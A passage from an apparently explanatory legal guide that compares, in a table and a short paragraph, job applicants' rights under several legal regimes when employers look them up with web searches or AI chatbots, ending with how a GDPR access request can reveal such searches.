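| Must the employer tell her it searched the web? | Not beforehand; she can ask about sources after a rejection | No | Only in broad categories | Yes, within a month | No, only that it uses AI |
| Can she see the sources? | Yes, by name under the drafts | Only through a lawsuit | Usually only categories | Yes, if the employer knows them | No |
| Can she correct them before the decision? | No, only afterwards | No | Yes, if she knows about them | Yes, if she learns of them in time | No |
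| Does a recruiter's chatbot search count? | Probably only if it scores, ranks or recommends | Possibly | Not if the recruiter really decides | Yes | Probably not for one search |
| Who can enforce? | Attorney general, once the court allows it | State civil rights agency, or her own lawsuit | Privacy agency and attorney general | Regulators, or her own lawsuit | National regulators |

Of the three sets of rules, the GDPR gives an applicant the strongest rights, but a recruiter can easily look her up in a chatbot and ignore the duty to notify her. To check, she can send the employer an access request without knowing or proving that anyone searched for her. The employer generally has to reply within a month. A thorough reply should include any conversation about her that remains in the recruiter's chatbot account, but if the recruiter has deleted it, there may be nothing to send.
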